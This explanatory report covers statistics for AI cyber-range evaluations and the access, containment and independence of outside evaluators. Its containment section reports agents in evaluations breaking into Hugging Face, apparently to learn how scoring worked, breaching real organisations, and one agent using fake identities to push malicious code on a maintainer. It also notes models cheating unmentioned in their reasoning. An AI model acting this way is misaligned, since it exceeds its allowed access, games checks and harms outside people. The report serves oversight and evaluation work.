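Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three runs and failed in seven. The test conditions were presumably the same each time, so much of the difference in outcome was probably chance. A completion rate is therefore an estimate of a probability, and ten runs give only a rough estimate.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each token at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical runs should produce identical text. In practice they don't, because tiny rounding differences on the developer's servers can change which token ranks as most likely. A slower reply from a machine in the range can also change what the model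 reads next.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on programming tasks. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten rounds of the same 500 tasks for each set-up. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst rounds, depending on the set-up, and a temperature of zero did not remove the variation. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches.

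At the pump company, one run might start with the file server and find a useful password within minutes, while another spends hours on the email server. Results may vary more between runs on AISI's ranges than on the programming tasks because AISI's runs use compaction, and Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds did not. The summaries that compaction produces may keep different details in different runs.

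How much results vary between runs also depends on the type of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on six scientific benchmarks varied modestly where improvements came from routine engineering and more where they depended on an insight. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every finished run, although that finding might suggest erratic results on a range with no planted path. Their runs did vary in length, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took about a third of its median time. When a model nearly always succeeds, the completion rate doesn't show such differences, so evaluators should also publish the time and tokens for each run.

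### The Wilson interval

If a model completes a fraction p̂ of n runs, the usual interval for its true completion rate is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. This formula fails for small samples. After 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

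[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 runs, p̂ + z²/2n is 0.492, the part after the ± sign is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from 0.149/1.384 to 0.835/1.384, or from about 11 to 60 percent. If evaluators used this method on many tests, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Model and range | Completed runs | 95% Wilson interval |
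|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2 to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74 to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about a model's true completion rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 76 percent, it would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all of its next ten runs.

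The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success and does not affect the others. A change of checkpoint halfway through the test, or traces left by an earlier run, would break this assumption.

### Comparing two models

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be by chance alone. With nine successes in 20 runs, there are 167,960 ways to choose which runs succeed, and 62,120 of them divide the successes between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 6 to 3, in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 0.37, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference established.

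This does not show that the checkpoints are equally good, because ten runs each can detect only very large differences. With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 for a p-value below 0.05. If the true completion rates were 30 and 60 percent, ten runs each would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. An evaluator would need about 42 runs per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the standard formula, or about 49 with Fisher's stricter test. At AISI's figure of $85 for a long run, 84 runs would cost about $7,100. A government institute can afford that, but finding the time may be harder when access to a model lasts only a few days.

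The results on Cooling Tower strengthen the case for the newer checkpoint, which completed that range in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten runs there, a version of Fisher's test that covers both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is quite likely better, but the completion counts alone don't establish it.

On Zero Energy, the gap between the models is so large that a few runs are enough to show it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made two attempts and failed both, the p-value against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would still be about 0.01. More attempts do narrow the estimate of Sol's own completion rate, which could be as high as 66 percent after two failures but only 24 percent after twelve.

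The difference between two models' completion rates can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. If one model completes 13 of 42 runs and another completes 25 of 42, their intervals are 19 to 46 percent and 44 to 73 percent. These overlap slightly, yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.02.

### What the step counts add

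A pass-or-fail score gives very little information about a day-long run, and the number of completed steps gives more, especially for models that rarely finish. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found that scores on a continuous scale generally needed fewer trials than pass-or-fail scores to reach the same precision.

The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Because three of its ten runs completed the range, the standard deviation of the Mythos runs must have been at least about 7 steps. If Opus 4.6's runs also had a standard deviation of 7 steps, a standard test of the two means would give a p-value of about 0.07. The completion counts, 3 of 10 and 0 of 10, are weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.21.

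Step counts measure how far runs progress along the route, but they don't measure the chance of finishing it. The steps in a run depend on each other, so ten runs of 32 steps count as ten observations rather than 320.

Evaluators also show the spread between runs in different ways. On its chart for The Last Ones, AISI shades the area between each model's worst and best runs, while NIST gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the exploit-development results in its Kimi K3 assessment. More runs usually narrow a confidence interval, but the area between the worst and best runs can only stay the same or widen. A model may therefore look more erratic on AISI's chart only because AISI ran it more times.

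### Whether a model can succeed, and how often

One valid success shows that a model can complete a range under the test conditions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI said that a model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The later runs were still useful because they showed that the success was not a fluke.

Statisticians use separate measures for the two questions. If a model completes a range with probability p and the runs are independent,

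P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
P(success in all k runs) = pᵏ.

At a completion rate of 30 percent, ten runs produce at least one success 97 percent of the time, but all ten succeed only about 6 times in a million.

Putting an observed rate straight into these formulas is risky. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the first would give no chance of success in any number of further runs, although the true rate could be as high as 28 percent. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the second would give a 100 percent chance that every further run succeeds. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) show in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that this shortcut overstates how reliable models are over repeated attempts and understates how often they succeed at least once. They get better estimates by using the spread of results across many tasks, which is difficult for an evaluator with only two or three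 ranges.

Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* argues that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective from accuracy. This makes sense for an AI system that people depend on every day, but an attacker can often ignore failed attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of runs has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs, which would cost roughly $1,700 at $85 per run. Real attempts are less independent than runs on a range because a failed attempt may alert the target.

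When deciding whether a model needs extra precautions, evaluators should first consider whether it can complete the attack chain at all. One valid success is enough to justify considering precautions, even if it took many attempts. The completion rate matters more for estimating how much harm the model could do, comparing models, or finding out whether a new version is more dangerous.

Showing that a model can't complete a range requires many more runs, and ten failures are far too few. A model with a 5 percent completion rate would fail n runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 59 runs. To rule out a 1 percent rate with the same confidence, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000.

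### More runs or more networks

Repeating a test on the same range improves the estimate for that range only. If the pump company's network happens to suit a model, a thousand runs there would not show that the model fails on most other companies' networks.

NIST's *New Report* likewise distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population. NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two reasoning tasks but answered individual questions more consistently in one than in the other.

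Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much tasks can differ in difficulty. One of their models solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88 percent of them at least once in five attempts, and about 0.5 percent all five times. It actually solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent all five times. Evidently the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

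Suppose the same is true of company networks. Five kinds of network are equally common, and a model's true completion rates on them are 90, 70, 30, 10 and 0 percent, for an average of 40. The variance between networks is the average squared distance of these rates from 40 percent, which is 0.12. The variance between runs on the same network is the average of p(1 − p), which also happens to be 0.12. If an evaluator picks k networks at random and does n runs on each, the standard error of the average completion rate is

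√(0.12/k + 0.12/(kn)).

| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 36 points |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 35 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 16 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 12 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7 points |

Adding 40 runs on the same network, for a total of 50, reduces the error by about one percentage point. Spreading the 50 runs over five networks instead reduces it by more than half.

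Building a range takes much more work than running a test on it. Zero Energy took five months to build, so nobody will build 50 like it for one test. An easier option is to make varied copies of one range by changing its layout, its machine names and the locations of its weaknesses. Testing a model on these copies would show whether its success depends on such details. But the copies would still reflect the same builders' habits and contain the same kinds of weakness, so ten of them would provide much less information about how the model would perform against other companies than ten independently designed ranges.

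AISI takes both kinds of variation into account for its shorter cyber tasks. It randomly resamples the tasks and runs 1,000 times, recalculating the result each time to see how much it depends on which ones were included. In May 2026 it estimated how fast the length of tasks that models can complete was growing, but left out the ranges because it had only two. This caution was justified, since Tironi and colleagues obtained intervals 25 to 30 points wide even with 30 mathematics problems and five attempts at each.

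No formula can correct for a poor choice of ranges. The calculation above assumes that the evaluator picks networks at random from those attackers would face, whereas real evaluators use the ranges they have managed to build.

### Deciding when to stop

Giving every model the same number of runs can waste money on models whose results are already clear and leave too little for the others. AISI has published optstop, a free tool for deciding during a test whether more runs are worthwhile. It works with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations.

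After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that has a 97 percent probability by default of containing the true success rate, according to the tool's statistical model. The tool stops testing when the interval is narrower than a limit the evaluator has set, or when further results have almost stopped narrowing it. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to groups of tasks. If neither condition is met, the test continues to its planned end.

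Such a tool is riskiest to use on a model that almost never succeeds. After a string of failures, the interval narrows around zero, and the tool might stop just before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so it needs much more evidence to stop.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings with about 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials while changing the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. None of these settings involved a cyber range or had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately.

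The default settings would suit a range badly because they require an interval 5 percentage points wide. At a completion rate of 30 percent, that would take about 1,600 runs and cost roughly $134,000, while an interval 40 points wide would take about 25 runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that savings may be lower in tests with fewer trials, but that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot.

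An evaluator could start with optstop's shadow mode, which carries out every planned run and reports where the tool would have stopped. The evaluator should apply the stopping rules to completions as well as steps, because the average step count might become precise before the model has had a fair chance to finish once. The intervals should also be treated with caution. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time, and they did worst when the true rate was exactly 0 or 100 percent.

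Without a stopping rule set in advance, evaluators can stop when the results suit them. For example, if they always stopped at the first success and reported one success divided by the number of runs, the reported rate for a model with a true completion rate of 10 percent would average about 26 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the similar error of picking the best run after seeing the results. The Wilson interval assumes that the number of runs was fixed beforehand, so if optstop ends a test early, the evaluator should report optstop's interval instead.

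### Counting unfinished runs

AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that Inspect checks before each run whether to skip it, so Optstop drops only runs that have not started and does not leave any half-finished. Runs can still end early for other reasons, and the reason determines how to count them.

A run that reaches its token or time limit should count as a failure to complete the range within that limit. Excluding these runs would always give a 100 percent completion rate to a model that keeps working until it succeeds or reaches the limit, because only its successful runs would be counted. The failure applies only to the budget tested, so the evaluator should say how many runs were still making progress at the limit.

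If the model gives up or wrongly declares that it has finished, the run is also a failure.

An equipment fault gives no information about the model's ability, so the evaluator should exclude the run, report it and replace it if there is time. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy ended this way. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the result would have been 11 of 12 instead of 11 of 11, and the interval would have been 65 to 99 percent instead of 74 to 100. That would hardly change the conclusion, but counting several such runs as failures could change it substantially.

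Excluding runs interrupted by a fault can also bias the results. A fault that occurs at a random time is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, and long runs may be the ones in which the model is struggling. The remaining runs would then make the model look better than it is. Someone who doesn't know how well the run was going should decide whether the fault justifies excluding it.

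The same bias arises when an evaluator's access to a model ends while some runs are still going, because the count includes the quick successes but omits the slow runs. The evaluator can largely avoid this by starting the last run early enough for it to reach its token limit.

Sometimes the evaluator has to stop a run for safety, for instance because the model starts attacking something outside the range. The model's behaviour caused the stop, so it isn't a random fault, but nobody knows whether the run would have succeeded. The evaluator can report the completion rate both ways. With six successes, three failures and one stopped run, the rate is 60 percent if the stopped run counts as a failure and 70 percent if it counts as a success.

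## Independent evaluators: access, containment and repetition by a second body

More runs on the same range reduce the effect of chance, but they repeat any mistake in the network, the scoring or the choice of model version. A second evaluator can find such mistakes if it gets the same model and can publish its findings. Both conditions depend on an agreement made before the first run.

### Who asks for a test and who pays

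AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so British taxpayers pay for its tests. It can't force developers to share their models. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

An evaluator's access to a model can also depend on a third party. In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partner countries received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British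 official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to American organisations. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

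The restriction lasted a few weeks. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the US had reversed its decision. The same day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on permanent access.

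AISI's published results therefore cover only the models that others let it test. In September, AISI had no result for Mythos 5.1, but this was no evidence that the model was less dangerous than GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular is a private company with no government department behind it. It writes that it "worked with OpenAI" to assess GPT-6 Astra and thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it was able to do, but it does not state who paid. An evaluator hired by a developer has a reason to keep its client happy. A government institute with voluntary access has a milder version of the same problem, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop supplying models. That would leave the institute's staff with less to test but would not affect their salaries.

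A developer might welcome either a low or a high score on a cyber range, since a low score supports the case for releasing the model and a high score advertises its skill. So readers can't assume that the scores from an evaluator hired by the developer are too low.

Governments have interests of their own too. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, and officials in Washington would probably be content to see it score below American models. There is no sign that this influenced the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, but it is a good reason to let another body check the results. AISI, however, argued in 2024 that government evaluators have unique expertise in national security, which a hired company may lack.

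### What the developer hands over and who can edit the result

Once the two sides agree on a test, the developer decides which saved version of the model the evaluator gets, and for how long. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, which was long enough for 12 runs on Zero Energy but not for the kind of scaffold work that once took AISI two weeks. In a short test, it is therefore much easier to confirm that a model can complete a range than to show that it can't.

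Evaluators usually also need the developer to agree to switch off the safeguards that run on its servers. AISI can have them disabled because it is a "trusted testing partner". A university team with an ordinary account can't, so its results would reflect the model's refusals as well as its skill.

The evaluator needs the logs, ideally including the model's reasoning. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out passages where the model discusses cheating or recognises that it is being tested. AISI has reported that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so it evidently sees at least some of that reasoning.

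A reader can find out only part of this from the published accounts of two tests from 2026.

| Term | AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Not stated, but both are government bodies | Not stated |
| Model version | Kimi K3, a week after release | Checkpoint not stated |
| Length of access | At most about a week before publication | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | Not stated |
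| Runs | 10 on The Last Ones | Not stated |
| Token budget | 100 million per run | Not stated |
| Reasoning visible to the evaluator | Not stated | Not stated |
| Developer's right to edit or delay | Not stated | Not stated |

The two government institutes do better on the test conditions. In both cases, readers cannot tell whether the developer saw a draft, asked for changes or could have stopped publication.

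CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. But the same information can be both commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks. The number of tokens a model needed in a range test might be an example.

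A developer may also publish before the evaluator does. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.5, and AISI then reported a different score for the model on The Last Ones. An evaluator can avoid such confusion by publishing its account on the same day as the developer.

When an evaluator publishes findings that a developer would not welcome, that is some indirect evidence that it is free to publish. For example, AISI reported in September 2026, the month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders can't tell how many findings an evaluator left out. It would help more if evaluators briefly stated in each report who saw the draft, what changes they asked for, and how long they could delay publication.

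### Kimi K3: two institutes and one set of runs

The strictest way to verify a result is for a second body to run the test itself. Reading the first evaluator's logs takes less work and can reveal scoring errors, but the logs may not show that a protection was missing or that a machine was in the wrong part of the network. A second body that rebuilds the range from the same design will probably notice such differences, and might well have caught the router error in Zero Energy.

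A second body that repeats the test on the same range would inherit the weaknesses of its design. It can avoid them by testing the model on a range of its own, with a similar objective. If the model completes both ranges, the evidence of its capability is much stronger. If it completes only one, the evaluators have to find out whether the ranges differ in difficulty or one of the tests went wrong.

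The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, AISI and CAISI, then under earlier names, had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, just a week after Moonshot released the model. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs. NIST attributes the evaluations to "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout and does not say which institute did which work. The range belongs to AISI and the charts of the other results are credited to CAISI, which suggests that each institute mainly contributed the tests it knew best, though either could have made the ten runs.

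How much CAISI added depends on its role in the assessment. If it set up AISI's range on its own computers, it independently checked at least the equipment. If AISI made the runs and CAISI reviewed the results, CAISI's contribution was closer to careful peer review. Either way, there was one set of ten runs, so the assessment is a joint test and not a repetition.

Repeating the test with another ten runs would be a weak check on the completion rate. By Fisher's exact test, any second result from 0 to 6 completions would be compatible with the first result of 1 in 10. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10 percent, a faultless repetition would produce no completions about 35 percent of the time. At that rate, the second body would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one completion.

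The mean step count is a better check. If the runs have a standard deviation of about 7 steps, as the Mythos Preview results suggested, the means of two sets of ten runs should usually differ by no more than about six steps. A second evaluator whose runs averaged 5 steps instead of 17 would have good reason to look for a fault.

The only evidence that Kimi K3 can complete the range is one run. To verify the result, the second body should review that run's log and repeat the model's actions on a clean copy of the range. If the actions work again, the completion was real, even if the model rarely completes the range.

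### Why open weights allow repetition

An evaluator doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights can be downloaded. CAISI had already tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST judged to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A third evaluator who doubts such a verdict can download the same files and test them again, even years later. The developer can't withdraw the model, replace it with another version or ask to see the results first.

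When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the weights were not yet public. NIST reports that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited the institutes to a selection of tests, so they estimated the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark. NIST does not explain what the problem was. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI planned to run its set of 70 narrower cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released. An evaluator that runs the model on its own computers can also use secret tests without revealing them to an outside host.

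Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed reports that the licence allows anyone to use and modify them, and that its conditions for large businesses do not apply to internal use. In practice, only organisations that can rent a large set of AI chips can run the model. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, and processing input requires more. Two such organisations may also get slightly different results from the same weights if they use different software to run the model.

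Open weights let an outsider run Kimi K3, but repeating its assessment also requires access to the tests. ExploitBench, which tested exploit development, is public, so an outsider can repeat that part completely. Repeating the other part requires AISI's permission because its cyber range, The Last Ones, is not public. An outsider could run Kimi K3 in the open ranges of *AgentCyberRange* instead, but that would test a related claim rather than the same one.

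For a closed model, the second body needs the developer to provide the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards switched off and the same reasoning settings. The developer may have stopped running that version by then. It may refuse, or have to refuse, as AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows. A developer that wants others to believe a result could promise in advance to keep the tested version available to any evaluator on an agreed list, for example for a year. Someone other than the developer should write the list, because an evaluator the developer chose would be only partly independent.

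Evaluators can also depend on each other. AISI and Irregular ran their study of token budgets together, and SpecterOps helped design AISI's ranges. If AISI asked either of them to check a result, it would probably share some of AISI's assumptions. A body with its own range, scaffold and staff would be a better choice.

### Containing a model that is trying to attack

Once an evaluator has switched off a model's filters and told it to attack, only the model's training, the range's boundary and someone watching keep it from attacking systems outside the target. These safeguards failed at several organisations in 2026.

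In July, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "a wave of admissions" from other companies afterwards. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had also reached real organisations. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

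AISI had its own incident the same month. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs with internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

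Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. These figures are much weaker evidence about the two models than they appear, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If the runs were independent, the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

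AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so no model broke out of the test environment. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The main weakness was detection. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, but AISI had no system for watching the runs themselves.

Repeated runs make containment harder. If each run has a 1 percent chance of leading to an unsanctioned action, 122 independent runs have a 71 percent chance of producing at least one. The chance rises to 95 percent over the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1 percent completion rate. Barriers that were good enough for ten runs may therefore be inadequate for the number needed for a reliable negative result.

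AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

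Of these changes, monitoring during a run addresses the July failure most directly, because it could have flagged or blocked the first action on 25 July. The internet controls probably prevent more, but an evaluator should check which tools the model could reach before comparing completion rates from before and after those controls.

Anthropic took a similar step, writing on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both pauses were sensible, but they came just as developers were preparing more capable models. An evaluator that contains its tests well from the start also avoids losing weeks of access.

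AISI said it intended to have METR independently review its incident, although the two were still working out the scope. AISI is right to seek this review, since it expects developers to accept outside checks on their work.

Containment also has to keep people out, because an evaluator with access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off is an attractive target for a thief or a foreign intelligence service. The British defence think tank RUSI consulted 39 experts on this problem, including some from AI developers. Its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) presents a matrix relating kinds of access to security risks such as theft and manipulation of the model.

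In a range test, a developer that sends its model's weights to the evaluator risks losing control of the model, while an evaluator that installs its range at the developer's offices risks revealing the solution. If the developer keeps the weights and the evaluator keeps the range, the developer's servers still process the text of every run. Their agreement should therefore bar the developer from training on that text and set a deadline for deleting it.

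### Embedded evaluators and the pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, comes too late. Models can cause harm while only company staff are using them, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. The Hugging Face breach happened well before release, so no test of a finished product could have caught it.

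The argument also applies to attack capability, though less strongly. An evaluator inside the company could track a model's performance on a range across checkpoints and confirm that the version it tested was the one customers received. It could also search the training data for material that resembles the range, which an outsider testing a closed model can't do.

Anthropic was the first to report progress, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question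 in public.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish, so the public might never see their work, however good it is. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. The middle tier might be enough to verify a range result, because the evaluator mainly needs the right checkpoint, the logs and the freedom to publish.

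OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The table shows the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, employee-like access, no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological part of a risk report | Lowest tier, needs approval to publish |
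| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' control | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Selected checkpoints, logs and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, will publish some findings |

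*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms for publishing findings from its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

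Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This protection is useful because readers learn that something is missing and roughly where, but they can't tell whether the missing part would have changed the conclusion.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

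Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the access falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's researchers.

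The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why time on site matters. Mother Jones reports that the three outside investigators first got two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With four months, a team of six should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves.

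None of the six arrangements in the table is a cyber-range test. OpenAI's first phase covers how models behave during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic is also preparing to work with Faculty, an Accenture-owned AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, which could include attack capability. Claims about full attack chains still depend mostly on outside tests such as those by AISI, CAISI and Irregular.

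Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November 2026, so the six-week pilot would end in late December at the earliest. Apollo Research's four-month period would end around mid-March 2027.

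## From the range to real networks: defenders and realism

Even if a second evaluator repeated the Zero Energy test perfectly, they would still be testing an attack on a network that nobody was defending. Unlike the range, the pump company has staff who look at security alerts, employees who notice strange emails, and a few forgotten servers. Some of these differences make a range easier to attack than a real company, and others make it harder.

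### How a range differs from a company

The table shows how each feature of a range with no planted attack path, such as Zero Energy, probably affects a model's success compared with an attack on a real company.

| Feature of the range | Probable effect on the model's success |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches or responds | Raises it |
| Alarms carry no penalty | Raises it |
| The model starts with a connection to the network | Raises it |
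| The run ends when the model reaches the objective | Raises it |
| No real users | Mostly lowers it |
| Little accumulated clutter | Mostly lowers it |
| Few machines | Could do either |
| No cloud services | Could do either |

Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection but, as Help Net Security notes, no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's network) and no person or AI responding to incidents. A model loses nothing by setting off alarms there, so it has no reason to avoid them. Even a run that sets off a hundred alarms therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't hide on a real network.

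Real attacks are also harder because the attacker has to get into the network before the part that most ranges test, and has more to do afterwards. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI says that the Zero Energy results do not show whether a model could keep its access or cause harm in a live network. At the pump company, an attacker who controls the research network still has to copy the designs out before someone cuts the connection.

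Real users would mostly help the attacker, since they reuse passwords, trust convincing emails and save documents in the wrong place. Clutter would probably help too, because a large company tends to have old systems that nobody updates, and Zero Energy had none. On a range with a planted path, however, clutter hinders the attacker, because the way in already exists and every extra machine wastes the model's time, as the decoys in *AgentCyberRange* did.

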